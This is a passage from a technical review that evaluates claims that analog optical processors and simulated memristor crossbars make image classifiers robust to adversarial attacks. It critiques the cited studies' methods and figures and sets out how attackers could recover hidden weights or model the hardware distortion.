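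Nuclear engineers use a similar rule when they test safety calculations. The chance that 59 random runs all fall below the 95th percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5%, so the largest result exceeds the 95th percentile with 95% confidence. Both calculations assume that the random errors in the test follow the same distribution as the errors in real use.

A random test can correctly show that large errors are rare but still miss a serious worst case. In 11 of Roy and colleagues' models of a heat exchanger, none of the 1,000 random devices had an error above 1% in average pressure, but the device found by search did.

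An analog chip is often good enough if accidental errors rarely make it fail. Qin and colleagues recommend judging a chip by the accuracy that 99% of devices exceed, because the worst combination of errors may be too unlikely to guide a design. Training with random errors can also make a device more tolerant of other kinds of error. The diffractive classifier in *Robust class-gated single-pixel diffractive optical neural network with random-aberration-aware training* was trained only with random phase errors, but it also became more tolerant of misplaced detection areas.

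The rarity of harmful edits does not protect against an attacker, who can calculate one and use it repeatedly. Random tests would be more informative about this risk if researchers reported how far the scores moved as well as how many answers changed. If random edits to 784 pixels typically shift a margin by 0.14, and the device is close to linear with roughly Gaussian weights, the worst edit of the same size should shift it by about 3.1. For a network with nonlinear layers, this is only a guess that researchers would have to check by running an attack.

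## A fixed random optical layer used as a defence

An attacker needs a usable gradient to calculate a damaging edit, so one possible defence is to withhold it. In *Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients*, Cappelli, Ohana and colleagues (2021) tried this by putting an optical layer with unknown weights inside a digital image classifier. Five of the six authors list an affiliation with LightOn, the Paris company that offered the device through its cloud service.

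### A random matrix in a scattering material

The device is an *optical processing unit* (OPU). A laser beam falls on an array of tiny mirrors, each of which is either on or off, so the input x is a list of 1s and 0s. The light then passes through a material that scatters it, such as the white paint that Gupta, Gribonval and colleagues (2019), in *Don't take it lightly*, give as an example. Light from every mirror reaches every camera pixel by a great many random paths. The camera records

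$$m = |Ux|^2$$

where U is a matrix of complex numbers and the squared magnitude applies to each output separately. The arrangement of particles in the material determines U, which can have up to a million rows and a million columns. The owner knows the statistical distribution of its entries but not their values.

Suppose one row of U is (0.6 + 0.2i, −0.3 + 0.5i, 0.4 − 0.7i). With the first two inputs on, the field at that camera pixel is 0.3 + 0.7i and the intensity is 0.58. Turning on the third input changes the field to 0.7 and lowers the intensity to 0.49. Someone who did not know the row could not have predicted whether the pixel would get brighter or darker.

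The owner can measure the matrix U, and some users do. *Compressive Clustering with an Optical Processing Unit* (2022) describes how to estimate U from the device's outputs for known input patterns, much as Le Gallo and colleagues did with their crossbars. U therefore stays secret only until someone with access to the device measures it.

In VGG-16, a standard network, convolutional layers reduce a photograph to 512 numbers, and three more layers turn these into class scores. Cappelli and colleagues replaced the middle of these three layers with the OPU. In the white-box tests, the layer before the OPU produced 512 numbers, a *binarisation* step kept only their signs, and the OPU turned these bits into 8,000 intensities. A final layer computed the scores, and everything except the multiplication by U was digital.

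### Training around the unknown layer

Ordinary training (*backpropagation*) carries the error backwards through each layer, which requires the layer's gradient. For one camera pixel, whose weights u are one row of U, the gradient with respect to input j is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_j}\,|u\cdot x|^2 = 2\,\mathrm{Re}\big(\bar u_j\,(u\cdot x)\big)$$

where the bar means the complex conjugate and Re takes the real part. This requires the unknown weights. Binarisation adds a second obstacle, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

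Cappelli and colleagues get round both with *direct feedback alignment* (DFA):

1. The digital layer after the OPU trains by backpropagation.
2. The computer subtracts the correct answer from the predicted probabilities, which gives one error per class.
3. It multiplies these errors by a fixed random matrix B, which is unrelated to U. With ten classes, B turns ten errors into 512 training signals for the layer just before the OPU.
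4. Backpropagation carries these signals down through the convolutional layers.

Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout (2021) explain in *Benchmarking the Accuracy and Robustness of Feedback Alignment Algorithms* that a random signal can train a network because the forward weights adapt to the random feedback weights during training, which makes the signal more useful.

An attacker can propagate the same signal back to the pixels, but it approximates the true gradient poorly. Akrout (2019), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks without Weight Transport*, cites measurements of a related method on two large networks, where the method's weight gradients stayed more than 80 degrees from the true ones in most layers. At 80 degrees, a small step raises the loss only 17% as much as a step of the same length along the true gradient.

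### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Cappelli and colleagues tested the network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. In the white-box tests, which used the real device, the attacker knew everything except U and ran 50 steps of PGD. To replace the missing gradient, the attacker tried the DFA signal and, separately, a gradient computed with a smooth curve in place of binarisation and a different random matrix in place of U.

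The optical version's accuracy under attack was 20 to 40 percentage points higher than that of an ordinary VGG-16. The second replacement worked no better than the first. At the largest edit sizes, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to zero, while the optical version did better than chance. Part of the gap may come from a weaker attack on the optical version, because the attacker had only a rough guess at its gradient but had the true gradient of the ordinary network.

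The black-box tests used a simulated OPU and only images that the network had classified correctly. Each attack used an edit size of 8/256 and up to 15,000 queries per image. The strongest was the *parsimonious* attack, which searches through combinations of pixel changes instead of estimating a gradient. It fooled the ordinary network on every image tested from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With the simulated optical layer, it succeeded on 70% of the CIFAR-10 images and 76% of the CIFAR-100 images.

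Two weaker attacks, NES and bandits, estimate the gradient from the network's response to random changes. The layer lowered their success rates by 5 and 10 points on CIFAR-10, but by only about one point on CIFAR-100.

The parsimonious results also show that most of these images still had adversarial versions within a small edit size, so the layer had made those versions harder to find but had not eliminated them.

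In the transfer tests, Cappelli and colleagues computed adversarial edits on an ordinary VGG-16 and applied them to a network with the real optical device. This network kept 15 to 45 percentage points more accuracy than an ordinary target network on CIFAR-10, but only 3 to 10 points more on CIFAR-100. A version with about 80% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 resisted these attacks better than one with about 85%.

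### Which part provides the protection?

Cappelli and colleagues then tested the parts of the defence separately on CIFAR-10, using versions with similar clean accuracy. They trained all the versions with DFA. The table shows the results of adding binarisation, random projection (multiplication by U and squaring) or both.

| Added to the network | Fall in bandits success | Fall in parsimonious success | Resistance to transfer attacks |
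|---|---|---|---|
| Random projection | about 5 points | almost none | lower |
| Binarisation | about 5 points | 20 points | no worse |
| Both | 20 points | 40 points | somewhat lower |

The training method alone gave no protection against gradient-estimation attacks such as bandits. Binarisation probably helps because it rounds away small changes, so the attack gets little information for estimating the gradient. The random projection then mixes each flipped bit into all the outputs.

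The protection against transfer attacks came from the training method, and the optical layer slightly weakened it. Cappelli and colleagues suggest that a network trained with DFA learns different features from one trained with backpropagation, so attacks computed for one kind of network work poorly on the other. The features stayed robust when the team added an OPU afterwards and retrained only the classifier.

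Cappelli and colleagues acknowledge that hidden weights cannot explain the black-box or transfer results. A computer could carry out the same steps with a published random matrix, and a computer did simulate the layer in the black-box tests. The abstract of the conference version, also called *Adversarial Robustness by Design Through Analog Computing And Synthetic Gradients*, credits the training method with robustness to black-box attacks too, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the tests of the separate parts. Secrecy matters only in the white-box case, where it has to withstand an attacker who tries to replace or measure the layer.

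### Replacing a layer that has no usable gradient

Defences that hide the gradient have a poor record. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one machine learning conference and found that seven relied on hiding the gradient. Its attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

One of their methods is *backward pass differentiable approximation* (BPDA). The attacker runs the image forwards through the real network, including the layer that is hard to differentiate. On the backward pass, the attacker replaces that layer with a smooth substitute that gives roughly the same outputs. For example, if a defence cleans up an image without changing it much, the substitute can return the image unchanged. The gradients are slightly wrong, but over many steps they still lead to an adversarial input.

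Cappelli and colleagues reply that their layer hides its parameters as well as its gradient, so an attacker cannot build the substitute. They cite as support the failure of their second white-box attack, which they call a BPDA attack. But that attack uses an unrelated random matrix as the substitute, and Athalye and colleagues require the substitute to resemble the real layer. The test therefore shows only that guessing U fails, which is a much weaker result than showing that BPDA fails.

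An attacker can also train a substitute for a defence's secret step. Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022) did this in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* for image classifiers that depend on a secret key. They kept the classifier's known weights unchanged, replaced the secret step with a trainable function, and trained that function until the whole network classified the training images correctly. The attack, which requires no access to the secret step, broke an earlier defence that used a key to shuffle pixels, but it was less successful against their own defence.

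The same approach would suit the network with the OPU, since the white-box attacker already knows all the digital layers. Cappelli and colleagues do not report trying it.

Access to the device makes the attack easier still, because the attacker can then read the camera image, which is the output of the OPU's transformation. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018), which proposes a defence with a secret transformation, concedes that an attacker who sees the transformation's output could easily discover the key or train a differentiable replacement.

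### How long does it take to recover the matrix?

Cappelli and colleagues argue that recovering U is too slow and imprecise to be useful. For about 10,000 inputs and 100,000 outputs, they say recovery takes 72 minutes at a relative error of 32%. They estimate that reducing the error to 8%, a quarter of that, would take 16 times as long, or about 19 hours, because the time grows with the square of the precision.

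The 72-minute figure comes from *Fast Optical System Identification by Numerical Interferometry* (2019), in which Gupta, Gribonval and colleagues recovered matrices from a real OPU. The camera measures intensity but not phase, so their method recovers the phase by sending in a known pattern, several reference patterns, and the differences between the pattern and the references. If the fields at a camera pixel are treated as points on the complex plane, the intensity for each difference is the squared distance between the pattern's point and a reference's point. The distances to three or more suitable references locate the pattern's point, which gives its phase relative to theirs. Once the phases are known, U can be found by solving linear equations.

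Their results include much smaller matrices:

| Inputs | Outputs | Time | Error in reconstructed image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 32,768 | 1 minute | 10.2% |
| 4,096 | 65,536 | 6 minutes | 21.5% |
| 16,384 | 196,608 | 72 minutes | 32.0% |

The last column gives the error in an image that they reconstructed from the camera readings using the recovered matrix. Cappelli and colleagues wrongly treat it as the error in the matrix itself. Reconstructing an image is a separate problem that becomes easier with more outputs. With 1,024 inputs, the image error fell from 10.2% to 6.2% when the number of outputs quadrupled. The 32% is therefore little evidence of how accurate an attacker's gradient would be, and the 19-hour estimate is based on the wrong quantity.

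The matrix in the white-box tests was also smaller than the one in the 72-minute example, with 512 inputs and 8,000 outputs, or about 4 million entries instead of 3.2 billion. If the time needed to recover a matrix grows with its size as Gupta and colleagues calculate, this one would take about six seconds of computing on similar hardware.

An attacker might not even need the phases. Multiplying out the intensity at one camera pixel gives

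$$|u\cdot x|^2=\sum_j |u_j|^2x_j^2+2\sum_{j<k}\mathrm{Re}(\bar u_j u_k)\,x_jx_k$$

and the gradient depends on the same quantities. Turning on one input at a time measures every |u_j|². Turning on two at a time then reveals every Re(ū_j u_k). In the three-input example, the first two inputs give intensities of 0.40 and 0.34 separately and 0.58 together, so the real part is (0.58 − 0.40 − 0.34)/2 = −0.08. For 512 inputs, this takes 131,328 patterns, and the camera records all 8,000 outputs at once. At the 20,000 patterns per second that *Don't take it lightly* gives for the OPU, the measurements would take under seven seconds.

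This calculation ignores noise. With only one or two inputs on, the light may be too dim for an 8-bit camera to measure well, so a practical attack would use patterns with many inputs on, as Gupta and colleagues do. Still, the calculation suggests that the effort required for recovery does little to protect a network of this size.

No file on the host computer contains U, but an attacker who controls the host can send patterns to the device and read the camera. Cappelli and colleagues note that this access is enough to recover U, although they also say that U stays hidden even if an attacker takes over the host.

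They also propose changing U regularly, for example by changing the wavelength of the light, and then retraining the classifier. This would force the attacker to start again, but for a small matrix the attacker could probably finish before the owner had retrained. Between changes, U has to stay the same because, as *Kernel computations from large-scale random features obtained by Optical Processing Units* (2019) explains, the device is useful only if every input meets the same matrix. This also keeps an attacker's measurements valid.

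Larger matrices would offer more protection. A matrix with a million rows and a million columns takes about 8 terabytes to store, which Cappelli and colleagues consider the main obstacle to recovering one of that size. They did not test whether a classifier with a layer that large would be accurate or robust.

### ROPUST

In a follow-up, *ROPUST*, Cappelli, Launay and colleagues (2021) added the OPU to networks that were already robust. They took nine models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, that had been trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-10. They kept the convolutional layers unchanged and replaced each model's classifier with a new one containing an OPU with 512 inputs and 8,000 outputs. Training the new classifier on unedited images typically took about ten minutes on one graphics processor.

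They attacked the models with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn, each only on the images the model still classifies correctly. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The third looks for the smallest edit that changes the class. The fourth, *Square*, is a black-box attack that tries random changes and keeps those that help. The attacks that needed a gradient again used an unrelated random matrix in place of U.

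All nine models became more robust to these attacks and to edits transferred from the original models. Cappelli and colleagues show the gains only in charts. Clean accuracy stayed about the same or improved in every model except one.

The researchers removed parts of the defence from one model to find the source of the gains. Under a white-box attack, accuracy fell sharply when they revealed the weights to the attacker or trained without direct feedback alignment. Removing the binarisation or the squaring made no difference. The gain against the Square attack did not depend on the optics, since it also appeared when they retrained an ordinary digital classifier on unperturbed images. They could not explain this gain.

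*ROPUST* also includes an attack that uses partial knowledge of U. The attacker's matrix is a mixture of the true one and a random one, with some columns left entirely random:

$$U' = \alpha\,U\odot M + (1-\alpha)\,R$$

Here R is random, α sets how much of the true matrix U the attacker knows, and M is a mask of 1s and 0s that selects the known columns. The defence failed abruptly as α and the number of known columns increased, and even crude knowledge of U seemed enough to break it.

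Cappelli and colleagues then estimated where Gupta and colleagues' method would fall on this scale. They concluded that it could only partly reduce the protection, leaving the model more robust than the original. Their explanation is that the method finds a matrix that reproduces the device's outputs well but differs from U.

This explanation is less reassuring than it sounds, because the method cannot determine a row's overall phase from intensities. It may return the row multiplied by i, for example, which would turn the row in the three-input example into (−0.2 + 0.6i, −0.5 − 0.3i, 0.7 + 0.4i). The entries are quite different, but the new row still gives intensities of 0.58 and 0.49. It gives the same intensity as the original row for every real input, so it also has the same gradient.

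An attacker who uses the recovered matrix throughout the gradient calculation therefore loses nothing from these differences. Cappelli and colleagues describe using the recovered matrix in place of the transpose of U in the backward pass. If the rest of the calculation used fields from the true U, the phases would not match and the attack would be weaker than it could be. Comparing the recovered matrix with U entry by entry would also underestimate the attacker.

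### Later tests

No group outside LightOn appears to have published an attack on the optical layer itself. The closest later work, by Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout, tested feedback alignment in fully digital networks. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with DFA lost little accuracy under PGD and similar attacks. But even without an attack, it misclassified at least 32% of images, compared with about 10% or less for the same network trained with backpropagation.

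Training with random feedback did not improve robustness against the Square attack, which uses no gradients. This suggests that much of the apparent resistance to PGD came from the poor gradients that PGD was using. In a digital network, an attacker who knows the weights can compute the true gradient instead, however the network was trained.

Akrout's earlier experiments with handwritten digits support the same conclusion. A network trained with feedback alignment kept about 97% accuracy even at an edit size of 1. If pixels run from 0 to 1, an edit of that size can turn any image into any other, so no classifier could withstand a well-designed attack. Edits computed on a network trained with backpropagation did fool the feedback-alignment network.

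To test the optical defence directly, an attacker would first recover the 512 × 8,000 matrix. The attacker could then run PGD with the recovered matrix in place of U and a smooth curve in place of binarisation, and check the edited images on the real device.

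## Simulated memristor crossbars and attackers who know the hardware

An attacker usually has much less to recover from a crossbar than from the optical defence, where the whole weight matrix is unknown. The crossbar's weights come from a training file, and an attacker who has the file lacks only the errors that the circuit adds to the multiplication. Several groups have argued that these errors are themselves a defence. Most of their evidence comes from simulated *memristors*, which are programmable resistors that keep their setting without power.

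### How resistance distorts the output

The wires in a crossbar have resistance, as do the circuits that drive the rows and read the columns. Current flowing through this resistance lowers the voltage across the devices, so the column currents are smaller than they should be.

In the simplest case, all the unwanted resistance r sits at the end of a column. The current in column k is then

$$i_k = \frac{\sum_j g_{j,k}\,b_j}{1 + r\sum_j g_{j,k}}$$

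The numerator is the exact answer. In the earlier two-input crossbar, column A should carry 7 microamps, and its conductances total 40 microsiemens. If r is 5,000 ohms, the denominator is 1.2 and the current falls to 5.8 microamps. Column B's conductances total 30 microsiemens, and its current falls from 4 to 3.5 microamps. Column A still has the larger current, but the gap shrinks from 3 microamps to about 2.4.

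The *non-ideality factor* is the average fraction of the output that goes missing:

$$\text{NF} = \text{average}\left(\frac{\text{ideal output} - \text{actual output}}{\text{ideal output}}\right)$$

Column A loses 17% and column B loses 13%, so the factor is 0.15. The factor does not show how unevenly the columns lose current. If every column in a single-layer classifier lost 15%, the loss would never change the predicted class.

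Larger arrays lose a larger share of their current because more devices feed current through the same resistance. Arrays of devices with a higher resistance lose less. If r is 500 ohms and every device is at its lowest resistance, a column of 64 devices at 100,000 ohms loses 24% of its current. A column of 32 such devices loses 14%, and a column of 64 devices at 300,000 ohms loses 10%.

In real devices the conductance also changes with the voltage, so the error depends on the input. *GENIEx* (2020) models this effect using detailed circuit simulations and a small neural network trained to predict the output currents from the voltages and conductances. A simpler model based on formulas overestimated the loss of accuracy by 12.3% on CIFAR-100 and by 4% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

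### An attacker who ignores the crossbar

Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues used this method to simulate three crossbars in *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020). Two are 64 × 64 arrays, one with a lowest device resistance of 300,000 ohms and a factor of 0.07, the other with a lowest resistance of 100,000 ohms and a factor of 0.26. The third is a 32 × 32 array with a lowest resistance of 100,000 ohms and a factor of 0.14. The networks were ResNets, a common family of image classifiers.

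The first attacker knows every weight but assumes the hardware multiplies exactly, and runs 30 steps of PGD under that assumption. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly.

| Images and edit size | Exact digital | NF 0.07 | NF 0.14 | NF 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 92.44 | 90.35 | 90.42 | 88.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 1/255 | 19.64 | 17.56 | 46.12 | 54.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 8.51 | 17.22 |
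| CIFAR-100, no attack | 71.42 | 63.89 | 62.44 | 55.48 |
| CIFAR-100, 1/255 | 5.78 | 6.53 | 24.22 | 28.47 |
| CIFAR-100, 2/255 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 4.55 | 8.27 |
| ImageNet, no attack | 69.56 | 65.2 | 64.9 | 62.5 |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 4.5 | 10.3 |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

On CIFAR-10, the most distorted crossbar loses 4.1 points of clean accuracy and gains 35.34 points under attack at an edit size of 1/255. The trade is worse on CIFAR-100, where it loses 15.94 points and gains 22.69. It therefore gets more CIFAR-100 images right overall only if attackers edit more than 41% of them.

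The gain also holds only for tiny edits. On CIFAR-10 it halves to 16.71 points at an edit size of 2/255 and vanishes beyond that. One would expect this of a transfer attack, since larger edits push the input far enough past the class boundary to work on slightly different hardware too.

The same effect is stronger with the black-box Square attack. With up to 1,000 queries to the exact network and an edit size of 4/255, Square cut that network's CIFAR-10 accuracy to 9.29%. The same kind of attack left the three crossbars with 36.47%, 73.79% and 71.18%. Square stops as soon as the exact network gets the image wrong, so many of its edited images probably lie just past the boundary. That would explain why even the crossbar with a factor of 0.07 gained 27 points, although it gained nothing against PGD on the same images.

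Roy and colleagues also tested a digital network that rounds its input to 4 bits. Against the same kind of attacker, unaware of the rounding, it kept 55.29% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 1/255. The most distorted crossbar did about as well, but its clean accuracy was 1.5 points lower. A gain of 35 points against an unaware attacker therefore doesn't require analog hardware.

### An attacker who uses the crossbar

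Roy and colleagues then gave the attacker a crossbar. The chips they consider cannot run backpropagation, so the attacker runs the image forwards through the network on the crossbar and records the output of every layer. The attacker then calculates the gradient backwards from those outputs, using the exact weights and ignoring the distortion. This is close to the BPDA method of Athalye and colleagues, with exact multiplication replacing the crossbar in the backward pass.

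The attacker always used the crossbar with a factor of 0.26, while the target varied. The table shows accuracy at an edit size of 1/255, alongside the earlier figures for an attacker who ignored the hardware.

| Target | CIFAR-10, hardware ignored | CIFAR-10, attacker has NF 0.26 | CIFAR-100, hardware ignored | CIFAR-100, attacker has NF 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NF 0.07 | 17.56 | 43.45 | 6.53 | 28.21 |
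| NF 0.14 | 46.12 | 31.78 | 24.22 | 10.86 |
| NF 0.26 | 54.98 | 28.84 | 28.47 | 9.73 |

When the attacker's crossbar matches the target, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 falls from 54.98% to 28.84%. The exact digital network had 19.64%, so the crossbar's advantage shrinks from 35.34 points to 9.2, about a quarter of its original size. The advantage shrinks from 22.69 points to 3.95 on CIFAR-100, and from 9.9 to 0.4 on ImageNet, where 0.4 points is four of the 1,000 images tested. With perturbations of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, it shrinks from 16.71 points to 1.36.

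Even the 9.2-point gain may be too high, because the attacker's backward pass still left out the distortion. Roy and colleagues simulate the distortion with a two-layer neural network, which is easy to differentiate, although they say that no simple differentiable function describes it. An attacker could include that network in the backward pass, with smooth substitutes for the rounding steps around it. Roy and colleagues did not try this, so nobody knows whether any of the gain would remain.

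### When the attacker has the wrong crossbar

Roy and colleagues conclude that, for an attacker, an incorrect crossbar model is worse than none. That is true of the least distorted target, where accuracy was 43.45% after an attack using the incorrect model and 17.56% after an attack using none. Their text gives the second figure as 0.60%, which is the result for ImageNet and makes the contrast look larger.

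The conclusion is wrong for the target with a factor of 0.14. The mismatched attack cut accuracy from 46.12% to 31.78% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.22% to 10.86% on CIFAR-100, so modeling the wrong crossbar was much better for the attacker than modeling none. A sensible attacker would try both attacks anyway. On that basis, the least distorted crossbar has no protection, since an attack that ignores the hardware already works against it.

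These mismatches are between different designs. An attacker who buys the same product as the target would have a closer match, apart from differences between individual chips. *Multibit neural inference in a N-ary crossbar architecture* (2026) distinguishes errors that shift all the cells in an array together from errors that affect each cell independently. Both make the output worse in proportion to their size, but independent errors do less harm because they partly average out across the array. If errors common to a whole product line cause most of the distortion, one chip from that line would give an attacker most of what they need.

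Attackers who didn't have the weights also did better when they had access to a crossbar. In one attack, they trained three substitute networks on the crossbar's outputs and attacked the substitutes. With perturbations of 4/255, this cut the accuracy of all three crossbars on CIFAR-10 to under 2%. When the attackers trained their substitutes on the exact network, the crossbars' accuracy stayed between 17% and 30%.

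Knowledge of the distortion can hardly be the whole reason. The crossbar with a factor of 0.07 behaves almost like the exact network, yet its accuracy fell from 17.15% to 1.95% when the substitutes had learned from a quite different crossbar. Perhaps those substitutes were better. Roy and colleagues could have settled this by using them to attack the exact network, but they do not report doing so.

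The slow simulation limited the Square attack to 30 queries. At 8/255, an attacker who queried a matching crossbar reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 66.6%, compared with 67.5% for the exact network under the same limit. The large gain against Square therefore disappeared when the attacker could query matching hardware, though an attack with only 30 queries is weak against either network.

### Adding adversarial training

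The standard digital defence is *adversarial training*, in which a network learns from edited images, either alone or alongside clean ones. In *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars*, Tao, Roy and colleagues (2021) ran such networks on the crossbars with factors of 0.14 and 0.26. None of their attackers took the hardware into account.

The distortion harmed adversarially trained networks more than ordinary ones. On the more distorted crossbar, their clean accuracy fell by an average of 10.3 points, compared with 6.4 for ordinary networks. Tao and colleagues measured the error layer by layer and found that it was larger relative to the signal in the adversarially trained networks' later layers, which influence the final scores most.

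Under PGD, the crossbar helped these networks only when the attacker's edits were larger than those used in training. For a CIFAR-10 network trained at 2/255, accuracy under a 2/255 attack was 69.42% on exact hardware and 66.26% on the more distorted crossbar. Under an 8/255 attack, the crossbar raised accuracy from 16.2% to 27.79%, and this gain of 11.59 points is the largest that Tao and colleagues report against PGD.

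They suggest that engineers could train with a smaller edit size and let the crossbar supply the rest of the robustness. Their figures for this network don't support the idea:

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean | PGD at 2/255 | PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at 2/255, on the NF 0.26 crossbar | 75.98 | 66.26 | 27.79 |
| Trained at 6/255, on exact hardware | 75.22 | 67.25 | 37.69 |

The exact network with stronger training has almost the same clean accuracy and does ten points better against the larger edit. Its test was also harder, because the attacker had its true gradient.

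Tao and colleagues also added random Gaussian noise, matched in size to the crossbar's errors, to the layers of an exact network. This gave about half the gain. They take the other half as a sign that the crossbar's errors are special in some way. A simpler explanation is that these errors are systematic, so they move the class boundaries in a consistent way that an unaware attacker has not allowed for but an aware one could.

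### A smaller fall from a lower starting point

Bhattacharjee and Panda (2020) report in *Rethinking Non-idealities in Memristive Crossbars for Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* that crossbars improve robustness by more than 10 to 20%. They simulated arrays of 16 × 16, 32 × 32 and 64 × 64 devices, with wire resistance and random device errors of 10%. Unlike Roy and colleagues, they left out errors that depend on the input, so each distorted layer is still a matrix multiplication, but with altered weights.

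Robustness here means a smaller fall in accuracy under attack. Under PGD at 2/255, a CIFAR-10 network lost 83.66 points of accuracy in software. On the 64 × 64 crossbars, it lost 70.28 points when the attack was generated using the software model and 67.92 points when it was generated using the distorted model.

Comparing drops in accuracy can mislead, because a network with lower clean accuracy has fewer points to lose. In Roy and colleagues' matched attack at 2/255, accuracy fell from 92.44% to 0.51% on exact hardware and from 88.34% to 1.87% on the crossbar. The drop was 5.5 points smaller on the crossbar, but three quarters of that difference comes from the crossbar's lower clean accuracy, and both networks are useless under attack.

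Something similar probably explains much of Bhattacharjee and Panda's result. When they raised the edit size from 2/255 to 32/255, the software network's accuracy fell only three points further, which suggests that the attack had already destroyed nearly all of it at 2/255. Once accuracy under attack is near zero, the fall is about equal to the clean accuracy. They also found that larger crossbars had lower clean accuracy and smaller falls, as this explanation predicts.

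The distortion they simulated may have been severe. They set the readout resistance to 1,000 ohms and the device resistance between 20,000 and 200,000 ohms. By the simple formula above, a column of 64 devices would lose between 24% and 76% of its current to the readout alone.

Under PGD, attacks computed on the distorted model did less damage than those computed on the software model. This is odd, because an attacker with the right weights should do at least as well as one with the wrong weights. When a direct attack does less damage than a transferred one, the direct attack is usually not working properly. Bhattacharjee and Panda do not give the number of PGD steps, so it is hard to say what went wrong. *Efficiency-driven Hardware Optimization for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks* (Bhattacharjee, Moitra and Panda, 2021) repeats the crossbar results with the same two kinds of attack.

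### Training with broken devices

Some memristors get stuck at one conductance and no longer respond to programming. In *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks* (2024), Joksas, Muñoz-González and colleagues simulated small networks for Fashion-MNIST in which 10% or 20% of the devices were stuck at their lowest conductance.

One stuck device can cause a large error in a weight. The design uses a pair of devices for each weight and represents zero by setting both to the middle of their range. If one of the pair sticks at the bottom, a weight that should be zero becomes half the size of the largest weight in the layer. With 20% of devices stuck, 36% of weights have at least one stuck device.

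*Nonideality-aware training* prepares the network for stuck devices. Each training step treats a new random 20% of devices as stuck, so the network learns not to rely on any one weight. The trained network then tolerates device failures on a chip better, even though the devices that fail there are different ones.

The attacker ran FGSM on an exact model without stuck devices. Stuck devices lowered the clean accuracy of ordinarily trained networks and gave no clear advantage under attack, as the accuracies with and without them converged at large edit sizes. Roy and colleagues' results were more favourable to the hardware. Networks trained with stuck devices kept higher accuracy across the range of edit sizes. Joksas and colleagues show these results only as curves. Training for 20% stuck devices worked better than training for 10%, even when only 10% were stuck.

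Part of the advantage comes from the trained networks' higher clean accuracy. Joksas and colleagues suggest that random faults also work like the noise that engineers sometimes add in training to make digital networks more robust. If so, the benefit comes from the training, and a digital network could get it without stuck devices. They did not test an attacker who knew which devices were stuck, or one who used PGD.

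They point out that reprogramming devices with weights fixed in hardware often takes special equipment, so if someone finds a new attack after the chips have shipped, the manufacturer may have to recall them.

### Attacks that exploit device errors

Errors in a crossbar could also help an attacker who can find them. Lv, Li and colleagues (2021), in *VADER*, proposed an attack based on this idea, and they give more detail in *Variation Enhanced Attacks Against RRAM-based Neuromorphic Computing System* (2023). It works in four steps:

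1. The attacker runs PGD on the exact network. The network has had adversarial training, so this often fails.
2. A test of the chip shows which devices have the wrong conductance, and by how much.
3. The attacker computes the gradient twice, once with the intended weights and once with the actual ones, and picks the pixel where the two differ most.
4. The attacker adjusts that pixel in the direction of the difference. If the class does not change, the attacker adds another pixel, up to a total of ten.

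In simulation, the attack succeeded on nearly 100% of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. A version that used the exact network's gradient in step 3 did only slightly better than PGD.

Lv and colleagues state no limit on how much the ten pixels can change. They say the changes are too slight for people to notice but give no edit sizes, so the success rate is not comparable with results at 1/255 or 8/255.

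The method's success is also hard to explain, because step 4 increases the gap between the chip and its exact copy instead of the chip's own loss. In a single linear layer, this can backfire. Suppose each unit of a pixel's brightness should add 30 units to the correct class's lead, but adds 28 on the chip. Judged by this difference, brightening the pixel hurts the correct class, but it actually helps. Lv and colleagues do not report the obvious comparison, which is ordinary PGD on the same ten pixels using the chip's actual weights. They argue that this gradient is too close to the exact one to be useful.

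Lv and colleagues edited images in a way that disturbed the simulated chip but had little effect on the exact network. An edit that depends on one chip's particular errors would probably fail on another chip, so the attacker would have to test each target first. Lv and colleagues say that adversarial training that includes the device errors can resist the attack, but they give no figures.

They also report that device errors make a network easier to fool, the opposite of what Roy and colleagues found. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on edited images was 49.68% on a graphics processor and 30.90% on simulated memristors. But accuracy on clean images rose from 85.11% to 91.13%, which device errors alone would not cause. The memristor version had extra training to tolerate errors, which may have undone some of the adversarial training. On MNIST, where clean accuracy stayed almost the same, accuracy under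 attack differed by only about one point.

An attacker might also learn about a chip from its power use, as in *Enhancing Adversarial Attacks on Single-Layer NVM Crossbar-Based Neural Networks* (2022). When only one input is on, the current drawn depends on the total conductance of that input's row. In designs where larger weights need larger conductances, this indicates which pixels matter most, though not whether to brighten or darken them. The design that Joksas and colleagues simulated would not leak this information, because the two conductances for each weight always have the same sum.

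### Simulations from 2025 and 2026

A limited search up to October 2026 found no newer simulation that repeats Roy and colleagues' comparison of attackers with and without access to the crossbar. Recent work has improved models of the hardware and methods of training for it, but has not tested adversarial inputs.

*MemIntelli* (2025) describes a simulator that includes errors that vary between readings, whereas the model Roy and colleagues used always gives the same output for the same input. The varying errors would make the attacker's measurements noisier, but an attacker who can repeat a reading could average them out, as with shot noise in an optical device.

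*Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks* (2026) proposes retraining a network on a model of the analog hardware before programming the weights, which should recover some clean accuracy. This requires an accurate software model of the hardware's distortion, and an attacker who obtained that model could use it to compute adversarial inputs.

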